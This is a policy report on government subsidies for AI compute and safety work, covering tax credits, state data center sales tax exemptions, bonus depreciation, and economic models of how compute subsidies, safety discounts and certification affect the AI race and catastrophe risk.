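# Designing and evaluating subsidies for AI compute and safety hiring

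## What these subsidies are and why governments offer them

Governments subsidise AI mainly through compute, meaning the chips, servers and data centers that companies use to train and run AI models, or processing time on that equipment. In the United States, the most common form is a state sales tax exemption for data center equipment. Since 2025, several researchers and advocates have proposed subsidising safety-relevant work, which is intended to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Examples include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems act as people intend. These subsidies would go mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

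Little of this support appears in a budget as spending. Economists call such support a tax expenditure, meaning revenue that a government gives up through a special exemption, deduction or credit. A $10 million exemption can cost a state as much as a $10 million grant, but nobody has to vote for it again each year. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, describes the AI boom as "funded in part by preferential tax policies". How much a company gains from such a policy depends heavily on the policy's form.

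### What $10 million of spending earns under each form

Suppose a company spends $10 million in a year on whatever the subsidy covers, either servers or safety researchers' salaries. The company pays federal income tax at 21 percent if it makes a profit and none if it makes a loss. The table gives the value of each form of subsidy in that year (author's own calculation).

| Form | Terms in the example | Profitable company | Company making a loss |
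|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax exemption | 6.25% tax waived on servers | $625,000 | $625,000 |
| Extra deduction | Further 50% of salaries | $1,050,000 | Nothing yet |
| Accelerated write-off | Full cost of servers in year one, not over five years | About $289,000 | Nothing yet |
| Ordinary credit | 25% of salaries | $2,500,000 | Nothing yet |
| Refundable credit | 25% of salaries | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 |
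| Grant | $2.5 million in cash | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 |

An exemption removes a tax altogether. The 6.25 percent is the Texas sales tax rate, which qualifying data centers there do not pay, according to National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. A buyer owes sales tax whether or not it is profitable, so the exemption helps both companies. The profitable one gains $493,750, less than the amount in the table, because it could have deducted the sales tax from its taxable income.

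A deduction lowers the income on which a company pays tax. Every business can deduct wages, so a wage deduction is a subsidy only when the law lets a company deduct more than it spent. The LessWrong post *Tax incentives for AI safety* suggests letting AI companies deduct an extra 50 percent of safety researchers' salaries. On $10 million of salaries, the extra deduction would be $5 million, which saves $1.05 million at a 21 percent tax rate. A company making a loss can usually carry the unused deduction forward to a profitable year, but it gets no cash in the meantime.

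An accelerated write-off changes only when a company deducts the cost of equipment. Companies normally spread the deduction over several years, but the federal rule known as bonus depreciation lets them take all of it at once. Either way, the servers produce $10 million of deductions and $2.1 million of tax savings. With five equal yearly deductions, the first immediate, the company would save $420,000 a year. At an 8 percent annual discount rate, those five savings are worth about $1.81 million today, so deducting the full cost immediately is worth about $289,000 more.

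A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25 percent credit, which is the rate used in the table. To use $2.5 million of credit in one year, a company must owe at least that much tax, which takes about $11.9 million of taxable income. A refundable credit pays the company cash when it owes too little to use the full amount. A grant also pays companies that owe little tax, without involving the tax return, but if it counts as income, a profitable company keeps only $1.975 million of a $2.5 million grant.

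A subsidy's value can change several times over depending on whether it is worded as a tax credit or an income exemption. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains the 25 percent proposal using a hypothetical developer with $40 million of qualifying research. He calls 25 percent of that amount, $10 million, the "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income. A $10 million credit would cut the developer's tax by $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income would cut it by only $2.1 million, or about 5 cents per dollar of research instead of 25.

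The form of a subsidy also affects what officials can know about its cost. From 2017, Pennsylvania made data centers pay its 6 percent sales tax and then apply for a refund, with a statewide cap of $5 million a year. A 2021 law replaced the refund with an exemption (WPSU, *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption*, 2026). The value of the tax break on any one server barely changed. But the old cap would have been reached after about $83 million of purchases statewide a year (author's calculation), and refund claims gave the state a record of the cost. The Department of Revenue now has no direct way of tracking it.

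### Why governments pay

States subsidize compute because they want the investment inside their borders. When Amazon announced $20 billion of AI infrastructure in Pennsylvania in 2025, Governor Josh Shapiro promised hundreds of well-paid jobs and new revenue for local communities, WPSU reported. States also compete with each other for these projects. Virginia had an early lead in data centers, began losing projects to North Carolina and other states in the late 2000s, and introduced a sales tax exemption to win them back, according to *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak 2026). Other states copied the exemption. Virginia's recovery is consistent with the exemption having mattered, but the state also had dense fiber networks and decades of internet business around Ashburn, and we can't separate these causes from this history alone.

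States use sales tax exemptions because data centers spend so much on equipment and replace it so often. Walczak cites a model of a data center with $1 billion of capital investment and $33 million of annual profit. At average state and local rates, it would owe $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year and about $9.7 million in each later year, which is 29 percent of its annual profit.

National governments have a different aim. They want enough computing power in the country to keep its AI industry ahead of rivals. The White House has described AI as a race that America must win. Federal tax law favors building data centers anywhere in the country through bonus depreciation, and Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* points out that it also subsidizes corporate borrowing. These rules apply to business investment in general, and AI companies benefit because they buy so much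 equipment. The two aims can conflict. If Ohio pays a company to build a data center there instead of in Indiana, Ohio benefits but the country's total computing power does not increase.

The argument for safety subsidies starts from an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million. The developer expects $8 million of benefit for itself, from fewer failures and more trusting customers, and the project would also spare the public $6 million of harm. The developer declines, though the total benefit would be $14 million. A 25 percent credit lowers the developer's cost to $7.5 million, so it goes ahead. The government pays $2.5 million, and the project yields $4 million more than its full $10 million cost (author's own illustration, ignoring the cost of raising the tax).

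The same arithmetic shows how a credit can fail. If the developer expected $7 million, the credit would be too small to change its decision. If it expected $11 million, it would have run the project anyway, and the government would spend $2.5 million without changing that decision.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue in *Racing to Safety* that the gap between private and public benefit is wide. They say AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because the companies capture the rewards of powerful AI while society bears the gravest risks. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) adds a reason specific to research: a company that shares a new safety technique pays to develop it, and its competitors then use it for free.

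Arbel accepts that frontier developers are rich enough to pay for safety themselves, but says the credit is meant to change how they allocate their money, not to finance them. He compares it to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, under which the United States subsidised research on rare diseases by drug companies that already had plenty of money. His example from AI is OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 percent of the compute it had secured and, he writes, gave it 1 to 2 percent. That supports his view that safety loses out inside a well-funded company. It is less clear whether a 25 percent discount would have changed the decision, since OpenAI could have used the same chips for its next commercial model.

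Arbel's other main example weakens the case for subsidies. Volvo gave away its three-point seat belt design in 1959 and built a reputation for safety that helped it sell cars. To the extent that AI customers reward safety in the same way, developers already profit from it and need less public money.

A government could also require companies to do safety work. In California, a bill by State Senator Josh Becker would make major developers dedicate a percentage of their research to safety and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). A mandate corrects the same externality at the companies' expense. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel defend a credit on political grounds, because lawmakers see mandates as handicapping American companies against Chinese ones and a credit avoids that complaint.

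### The but-for share

A subsidy achieves something only if it changes what companies do, whatever the government's reason for offering it. Activity is additional if the subsidy caused it and non-additional if it would have happened anyway. The but-for share is the fraction of subsidised activity that is additional.

Suppose a state exempts ten data centers from sales tax, and each would otherwise owe $1 million. Without the exemption, three of them would have been built elsewhere or not at all. The other seven would have been built in the state anyway, so the but-for share is 30 percent.

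The revenue forgone is $10 million, which is the tax due on all exempted activity, assuming the exemption changed nobody's behavior. But the state would never have collected the $3 million from the three data centers that came because of the exemption. It therefore gave up $7 million to gain three data centers, or about $2.3 million each. The $10 million figure overstates the state's loss, while $1 million per project greatly understates the price of each project the state gained. The three data centers may also bring other taxes and costs. The same reasoning applies to a credit for hiring ten safety researchers when the developer had already planned to hire seven.

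Official figures often measure only forgone revenue. In the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026), the state's legislative auditor estimated that a tax exemption for data centers in three urban counties saved its users $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026. The review's estimates of the effects of ending the exemption do not account for changes in taxpayers' behaviour. But the auditor found that companies had used the exemption only to refurbish existing sites, not to build new data centers, and therefore recommended letting it expire.

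Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a subsidy, and the company has an incentive to say it would have left. Indiana Public Media's *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* (2026) reports that development officials in St. Joseph County indicated in 2024 that Amazon would walk away without local property tax abatements (tax reductions for an agreed period). The county council approved the abatements, which cost $38 million in the first half of 2026. Randy Figg, a council member who voted for the package, now thinks Amazon would probably have stayed without it. The city of Kokomo refused abatements from the start, and the developer Digital Realty agreed to build there anyway.

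Kokomo is better evidence than Figg's view, which is hindsight, because it shows what Digital Realty actually decided. But it bears only on local abatements, since Indiana exempts qualifying data centers from state sales tax whatever a city decides.

### Is a sales tax exemption a subsidy at all?

Whether a tax break counts as a tax expenditure depends on whether it is "special", and so on what tax a company would normally pay. Experts disagree about what that normal tax is for data center equipment.

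Walczak, writing for the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group that favours lower taxes, regards a normal sales tax as a tax on final consumption, so a business should pay none on what it uses to make something else. Otherwise the tax enters its prices, and consumers pay sales tax on a price that already includes some, a problem known as pyramiding. On this view, a server is production equipment just as a metalworking machine is. Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 exempt manufacturing machinery automatically, without requiring any promise about jobs. Only New York and West Virginia do the same for all data centers. Most other states attach conditions to the data center exemption. Walczak regards this as an accident of history, because lawmakers wrote the old exemptions for factories and added new ones as incentives when data centers arrived. He notes that Texas forgoes $11.5 billion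 a year on manufacturing with no opposition, while the press treats a data center exemption roughly a tenth the size as a giveaway.

LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025), in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, use the tax as states impose it as their baseline. They treat data center companies as the end users of their equipment, who "would normally pay sales and use taxes" like other buyers. They also argue that these exemptions meet the definition of a tax abatement in the accounting rules for American state and local governments, because the state agrees to give up revenue and the company agrees to invest or hire. Their organisation, Good Jobs First, tracks corporate subsidies and wants states to cancel the exemptions.

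LeRoy and Tarczynska would count Texas's tax exemption on $10 million of servers as a $625,000 subsidy, but Walczak would not. If Texas repealed the exemption, they would say it had ended a subsidy, and he would say it had imposed a $625,000 penalty on one industry.

Economists widely support Walczak's principle, but no state follows it fully. He concedes that every state's sales tax reaches some business purchases. An exempt data center is treated like a factory, but better than an office that pays sales tax on its computers. Critics also point out that many of the services data centers sell escape sales tax. Walczak replies that many of those services are inputs to other businesses, whose final products the state can tax. He estimates that free, advertising-funded services, which no sales tax reaches, make up only about 15 percent of output, though he admits the figure is imprecise.

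He goes too far in claiming that faster growth in data centers has not "cost" Ohio any revenue. That is true of the data centers that came because of the exemption, but Ohio gave up tax it could have collected from those that would have come anyway. How much it could have collected depends on the but-for share, the fraction of data centers that came only because of the exemption. A legislature can work on that question without settling whether collecting the tax would have been good tax design.

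### Where things stand in late 2026

Washington's auditor counted at least 38 states with tax incentives aimed specifically at data centers in July 2026. In February, Miller (2026) had counted 37 in *State Responses to Data Center Growth*, a presentation for the National Conference of State Legislatures. All 37 offered at least a sales tax exemption, and five offered partial property tax abatements. Thirty-two required a minimum investment, ranging from $5 million to $500 million. Walczak also counts 38 states, but his total includes five that have no general sales tax to waive.

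Several of these programs are shrinking or on hold. In 2026, legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict them, and eight states passed one, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group. Only Maine repealed all its data center subsidies. Governors paused programs in Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio, and Arizona suspended new exemptions for three years. In Texas, 23 of 31 senators and senators-elect have signed on to a repeal bill for the 2027 session. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes several proposals in Congress that would bar data centers from bonus depreciation.

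Safety credits, by contrast, appear to exist only as proposals. The only enacted law listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated in August, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. The tracker is selective, so it may have left out an enacted safety credit. The closest federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), would create a credit for training workers in AI, not for safety. Safety research that meets the legal definition may already earn the general research tax credit, but so may research on making models more powerful. Because the credit can lower the cost of both, it gives developers no reason to shift money from one to the other.

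## Choosing what to pay for: compute, safety work or safety results

A developer can use the same chips to test a model for dangerous abilities or to make it more powerful. Subsidising chips therefore lowers the cost of both. A government could instead subsidise only safety work, or pay only developers that meet a safety standard. Safety subsidies exist only as proposals, so the comparison has to rely on economic models.

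### Does cheaper compute make developers safer?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers competing to build an advanced AI system. Each developer buys compute and divides it between safety and performance, meaning how capable its system is. Performance is

p = B·Xp^β

Here Xp is the compute spent on performance, B is the developer's productivity, and β sets how fast performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. Safety is

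s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Xs is the compute spent on safety, and A and α play the same roles for safety as B and β do for performance. The last term makes safety harder to achieve as performance rises, and θ sets how much harder. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety.

The quantity s is the odds that a developer causes no disaster. Odds of 4, or 4 to 1, mean an 80 percent chance of causing none.

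A developer's chance of winning the contest equals its share of the developers' total performance. The winner collects a prize only if nobody causes a disaster, which would harm every developer. Extra performance raises a developer's chance of winning but lowers the chance that the winner collects a prize.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ)

If both kinds of compute grow by a factor of c, the added safety compute multiplies s by c^α and the added performance compute divides it by c^(θβ). Overall, s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ), so more compute raises safety only if α exceeds θβ. The table shows the effect of doubling all compute for a developer with α = β = 0.5 that starts with an 80 percent chance of causing no disaster (author's calculation).

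| θ | α − θβ | Change in the odds of safety | New chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | × 1.19 | 82.6% |
| 1 | 0 | None | 80% |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | × 0.84 | 77.1% |

Cheaper compute may also change how a developer divides its compute. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this by finding the Nash equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing its own spending. When developers are identical, the threshold is still α/β, and cheaper compute raises safety if θ is below it and lowers safety if θ is above it.

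Bonus depreciation applies nationwide, so it could improve or worsen safety. A state tax exemption that only draws data centers away from other states should have little effect on safety.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that extra resources can help or harm, but for a different reason. In their model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Above it, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway.

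UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. If this is right, a compute subsidy designed to attract new frontier developers could raise risk, even if the same subsidy to a few established developers would lower it.

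### Subsidising only one developer

A government could also subsidize compute for one developer but not its rivals. In an example with invented numbers (author's own calculation, using the equations of Jensen and colleagues), two identical developers have α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5. A disaster would cause each a loss equal to half the value of the prize. At the market price, each splits its compute equally between performance and safety and has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 81 percent.

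If the government halves the price for one developer, that chance falls slightly, to 80.7 percent. The subsidised developer spends some of its savings on performance. Its rival tries to keep up by moving compute from safety to performance, so both become a little less safe.

If the government instead cuts one developer's price by 99 percent, the chance of no disaster rises to about 85 percent. The favoured developer now has an 82 percent chance of winning, and its rival cuts performance compute by almost 40 percent. Because its rival is less of a threat, the favoured developer can put most of its cheap compute into safety. In the model, the chance of no disaster approaches 100 percent as one developer's price approaches zero, provided that developers would lose something in a disaster.

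*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research, calls this result "not particularly helpful" unless a government can afford an enormous subsidy. The result also depends on the prize having a fixed value. In practice, a developer with a better model can usually sell more of it, so a dominant company might keep spending on performance even with no rival close behind.

Giving a modest subsidy to the developer that cares most about safety can also backfire. Jensen's *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* models a developer that is more cautious than its rival because it expects to lose more from a disaster. In most of the cases he tried, it was safer to charge the cautious developer more for compute than its rival. His tentative explanation is that a cautious developer that falls behind cuts safety less than a careless rival would to catch up. He suspects that the result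 depends on assuming that even a losing developer can cause a disaster.

The result changes if only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is easy. If the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, it is always better to subsidise the one that thinks safety is hard. If their beliefs differ only moderately, it can be better to subsidise the one that thinks it is easy.

### Paying for compute, safety inputs or certified safety

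*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, which summarizes later work by the same three economists, covers conditional subsidies. One design discounts only what developers buy for safety research. Another discounts everything a developer buys, but only if an auditor certifies that its plans will meet a safety threshold. The economists conclude that both generally do better than unconditional compute subsidies, and that certification can be much more effective than a discount on purchases for safety research.

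The summary gives no figures, so the table below continues the example of the two identical developers (author's own calculation). It assumes a prize of $100 billion and the same terms for both developers. The three subsidies cost about the same. Compute is shown as a multiple of what each developer would buy for that purpose without a subsidy.

| Subsidy | Performance compute | Safety compute | Chance of no disaster | Public cost |
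|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 81.0% | None |
| 50% off all compute | 1.79 | 2.09 | 79.9% | $15.7 billion |
| 70% off safety compute only | 1.38 | 2.75 | 84.9% | $15.6 billion |
| 50% off all compute for developers certified 95% safe | 0.80 | 3.18 | 90.3% | $16.1 billion |

The untied subsidy leaves the world slightly less safe than no subsidy, because θ is above 1 in this example. The discount on safety compute does better, but developers also buy 38 percent more performance compute, because extra performance adds less risk once their systems are safer.

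Certification removes that temptation. A developer that buys more performance must also buy more safety to stay above the threshold, so racing becomes more expensive. Both developers end up with less performance compute than they had without a subsidy. Neither would do better by refusing the certificate and paying full price.

At half price, each developer would choose about an 89 percent chance of causing no disaster even without a condition, so a threshold of 85 percent would change nothing. The government would spend $15.7 billion, and a disaster would become slightly more likely. If the threshold were too high, developers would ignore the offer.

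The certifier also has to judge how safe a developer will be after it receives the subsidy, because a developer that looks safe today may spend the discount on performance and become less safe. The threshold applies to every developer that wants the discount, so a careless rival has a reason to improve instead of racing to catch up.

This job is difficult because the certifier must turn a developer's plans into an estimate of disaster risk, update the estimate as plans change, and be willing to refuse a company with billions of dollars at stake. In practice, it would probably have to certify something easier to measure. The German economic research institute ZEW has proposed paying for results on measures such as factual accuracy and harm prevention, with adversarial tests and public comparisons to deter gaming. The proposal is modeled on advance market commitments, in which funders promise,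 before a vaccine exists, to pay for one that works. But a developer could score well on factual accuracy and still build a system capable of causing a disaster.

The certifier needs good incentives too. *Both eyes open* (2023) considers two ways to pay regulators that check AI companies. A government could pay them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, but then they earn nothing extra when every company is safe. Or it could pay them in advance and take the money back if it finds wrongdoing they missed. That gives them a reason to look hard, but the government then needs another body to monitor the companies for wrongdoing the regulators missed.

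With a discount on safety inputs, officials judge spending instead of risk, which is easier. They still have to tell safety compute from performance compute, and developers have a reason to blur the difference. If a developer can relabel all its performance work as safety work, the discount becomes an untied subsidy. The choice between subsidizing safety results and safety inputs therefore depends on whether officials are more likely to certify an unsafe system or to pay for ordinary research labeled as safety work.

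### Subsidies compared with rules and fines

A government can also penalise developers that fail a safety standard instead of rewarding those that pass. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found that penalties, like certified subsidies, can do much better than discounts on safety inputs. Developers might welcome penalties, because each may prefer a race in which everyone is careful but cut corners because it expects the others to. A penalty large enough to stop developers cutting corners could leave them all better off.

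An earlier study of technology races, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), finds that punishing unsafe developers can slow them down but can also reduce innovation through over-regulation. It also finds that rewarding safe developers can speed up development while keeping it safe, which is a drawback if the government wants slower development.

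In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studied more ordinary harms, such as toxic output and bad advice. In his setup, one AI company supplies a model to several competing businesses, which adapt it for their own products. The supplier can pay for extra safety training. Each business then decides how much safety training its product needs and buys whatever the supplier has not provided.

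A safety subsidy can therefore fail if the government pays the wrong party. Suppose a business wants 100 units of safety training, and the supplier provides 60. The business buys the other 40. If a subsidy persuades the supplier to provide 80, the business buys only 20, and the product is no safer (author's own illustration). A subsidy to the supplier adds to safety only if the businesses have stopped buying their own safety training. Otherwise, the subsidy should go to the businesses.

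In his model, the amount of safety training a business wants depends on the cost of accidents divided by the cost of training, so a 25 percent subsidy for training has the same effect as a fine that raises the cost of accidents by a third. If the chance of an accident is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training, either policy makes the business want about 21 percent more training (author's calculation). The fine needs no public money, but it cuts profits and could slow adoption. The subsidy raises profits at taxpayers' expense.

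Tsoy also found that a minimum safety standard changes nothing if businesses already exceed it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that weak regulation can make AI less safe. Tsoy did not find this, and he attributes the difference to how they modelled safety costs and to their leaving out competition between businesses. His results assume perfect enforcement and exclude catastrophic risks, so they are more useful for deciding who should pay to make a customer service chatbot reliable than for deciding who should pay to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

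### Taking safety compute from customers or from research

When developers cannot buy more chips quickly, they have to take extra safety compute from other uses. A subsidy can influence how much compute they move without controlling which use it comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether it should come from serving customers or from research that makes models more capable.

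In Gan's main scenario, a developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from being able to do a programmer's job to outperforming top experts at everything. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI along the way, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

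Taking compute from customers reduces the services they receive now but does not delay the technology. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but also keeps the developer at each level of danger for longer and makes customers wait longer for better models. It also delays the end of development, when the chips used for capability research become available to customers.

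The better source therefore depends on how many of those chips customers can use. Gan finds that customers should give up compute for safety if they would end up with more than 63.5 percent of all compute. If they would end up with less, capability research should give up some too. This threshold applies when the government limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during development.

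Suppose that, in this scenario, safety's share of compute rises from 5 percent to 14.8 percent throughout development, with the extra compute taken from customers. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of safety's compute early cuts the chance to 51 percent with the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the early approach cuts it to 14 percent.

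The answer can easily change with the share of compute that already goes to capability research. If that share is above about 64 percent, Gan finds that research should give up compute however much customers could use. Anthropic's financial statements show that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more included research, but also free users and internal use, so the research share could be below the threshold. Gan nevertheless reads these accounts as a reason to take compute for safety work from capability research.

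An ordinary safety credit might leave capability research intact. Gan infers from Anthropic's statements that the company values compute more in research than in serving additional customers. A company with that preference would respond to a credit by serving fewer customers. A government that wants capability research to slow down has to write that into the credit's terms, for example by requiring that a minimum share of research compute go to safety.

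Safety research can also make models more capable, which complicates the choice. Gan tested 13 possible versions of how safety research works, choosing one fixed division of compute before knowing which version was true. Compared with having perfect knowledge, this raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points when safety work did not advance capability and, under his main assumptions, by up to 5.9 points when it did. Finding out whether subsidised research also advances capability could therefore be more useful than finding out exactly how productive it is.

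### Who ends up with a compute subsidy

The company that receives a subsidy may not be the one that gains from it. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ends up better off. For instance, if a government helps businesses pay for AI, the AI developer can raise its price and keep some of the money.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* how this could leave the businesses worse off. In their economic model, a developer charges for each use of its AI model and decides how much technical information to share. A business that adapts the AI model gets better at working with it over time, so switching to a rival's becomes less attractive. The developer may therefore charge a low fee at first to win the business's loyalty.

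Subsidizing use of an AI model increases use, which makes a high fee more profitable, so the developer may abandon its low-fee strategy. Suppose the fee is $10 and the government pays $2 of it, so the business pays $8. If the developer raises the fee to $13, the business pays $11, more than it paid without the subsidy (author's own illustration). In the economic model, the developer also shares less information, which makes the AI model harder to adapt. The business invests less in its product, and total welfare falls even before counting government spending.

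But Xu and colleagues also find that a small subsidy can lead the developer to share more information if it was already charging a high fee and restricting information to keep its customer. The developer, its rival, the business and consumers can then all gain. A government considering such a subsidy therefore needs to know how the developer currently sets its prices, and should watch whether they rise afterwards.

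Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, studied subsidies for the compute used in fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year to computing subsidies for companies that provide AI model services, and several other Chinese cities run similar programs.

In Qian and colleagues' model, an AI company charges two competing businesses to fine-tune its model on their data and to use the result. Compute subsidies help consumers only when compute and data preparation are fairly cheap. When those costs are high, policies that increase price competition between the businesses work better. Qian and colleagues conclude that subsidies may go from ineffective to effective as compute gets cheaper. Data preparation can also be a large cost. Thomson Reuters, for example, reportedly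 spent 4,000 hours refining 30,000 legal questions to train its AI legal assistant.

Neither of these two supply-chain models includes the risk of disaster, so a subsidy could pass their tests by giving consumers better products at lower prices and still speed up a dangerous race.

### How much weight the models can bear

Whether cheaper compute raises or lowers safety depends on θ, which nobody has measured. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which performance on some safety benchmarks improved steadily with compute, which is some evidence about α. They also cite a study in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. But a benchmark for harmless answers does not measure the odds of avoiding a disaster, and it is weak evidence of how those odds change as models become much more capable.

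The model also has only one input, compute, although safety research needs people too. It uses compute partly because companies can respond more easily to a change in its price than to a change in researchers' wages. If safety work depends mainly on people, extra compute improves safety only slowly, so α is small. If α is 0.2 instead of 0.5 and β stays at 0.5, the value of θ above which more compute lowers safety falls from 1 to 0.4 (this report's calculation). That strengthens the case for subsidising safety staff instead of compute, but the model cannot predict how many researchers a hiring credit would produce.

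Developers in the model also know each other's abilities and choose their spending once, whereas real developers keep secrets and change course as rivals advance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by the economists Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that adjust their speed over time. Those firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden. Secrecy would also make it harder to certify a developer's safety.

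The paper tests its claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, and does not prove them mathematically. It calls the results "robust observations about the model's behavior". The central condition, that α must exceed θβ for a uniform increase in compute to improve safety, follows directly from the equations and does not depend on those tests. The finding that a particular subsidy helps or harms in a race between unequal developers is less certain.

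A certified subsidy depends less on θ. Because the threshold sets the level of safety directly, a government does not need to know whether cheaper compute would otherwise make developers more or less careful. It still needs some idea of θ to predict whether developers will accept the offer and how much discounted compute they will buy. More importantly, it needs a way to measure safety that developers cannot easily game. Without one, a discount on clearly defined safety inputs is easier to defend, and an untied compute subsidy needs a justification other than safety.

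## Designing an incentive for compute investment

Virginia and Texas, the two largest data center markets in the United States, both exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and the exemptions have cost far more than lawmakers expected. In 2013, Texas forecast that its exemption would cost $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget period. It now forecasts about $3.3 billion for 2028–29, according to Gainey (2026), in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits*. Virginia's exemption cost about 900 times its original estimate in 2025, according to The Commonwealth Institute (2026), an advocacy group. AI has driven much of the recent growth, but the exemptions' terms determined how much of it the states paid for.

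### The instrument

Congress made the immediate federal write-off permanent in July 2025, after an earlier version had begun shrinking by 20 percentage points a year. Under interim guidance from the IRS (2026), companies can deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment at once if they acquired it after January 19, 2025. Equipment counts as acquired when the company signs a binding contract, so servers it had agreed to buy by that date get only the older, smaller write-off. This saves money, because a subsidy cannot change an order that a company has already placed. But Congress backdated the new write-off by more than five months, so it also covers orders placed before the law passed, when companies could only guess that it was coming.

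Without the write-off, companies deduct the cost of computers over six tax years, at 20, 32, 19.2, 11.52, 11.52 and 5.76 percent. On $100 million of chips, the write-off is worth about $2.6 million to a profitable company at an 8 percent discount rate (author's calculation). It would be worth slightly more if the alternative were five equal annual deductions, because the actual schedule puts more of the deductions early.

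The write-off works like an interest-free loan, so its cost to the government depends on the government's borrowing rate. At 4 percent, collecting the same tax later costs the Treasury about $1.4 million (author's calculation). The company gains more than the government loses as long as the company pays a higher rate to raise money than the government does.

A 6.25 percent sales tax exemption on the same chips saves the company $6.25 million, or about $4.9 million after income tax, and the state recovers none of it later.

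Because the write-off only shifts tax payments in time, a ten-year cost estimate can mislead. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that denying it to AI data centers would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. The government would gain $6.9 billion in the first year, but by 2036 it would be losing $1.1 billion a year because companies would be claiming the deductions they had to postpone. Their employer, the Tax Foundation, opposes the change, though it estimates that the long-run loss to the economy would be less than 0.05 percent. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) argues that the write-off should end for new data centers because demand is already strong enough to get them built.

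### What the subsidy covers

The table compares Virginia's terms, described in Wingfield (2026), *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, with the two sets of terms in *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*, from the Texas Comptroller, the state's chief tax official.

| Term | Virginia | Texas, standard | Texas, large project |
|---|---|---|---|
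| Minimum investment | $150 million | $200 million in five years | $500 million in five years |
| New jobs | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Minimum pay | 150% of local average | 120% of county average | 120% of county average |
| Duration | To 2035; 2040 or 2050 for the largest investors | 10 or 15 years | 20 years |
| Electricity | Taxed | Exempt | Exempt |
| Local sales tax on equipment | Exempt | Due | Exempt |

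Texas and Virginia both exempt servers, cooling equipment and backup generators. Texas excludes office supplies, janitorial equipment and anything a company rents for a year or less. Virginia excludes general building improvements and software that a company buys separately from its computers.

The two states differ most on electricity. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs $52.6 million and the Texas exemption saves the operator $3.3 million a year (author's calculation). Because the saving grows with electricity use, a wasteful site gains more than an efficient one. Virginia taxes the electricity, and in July 2026 it added a charge of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour.

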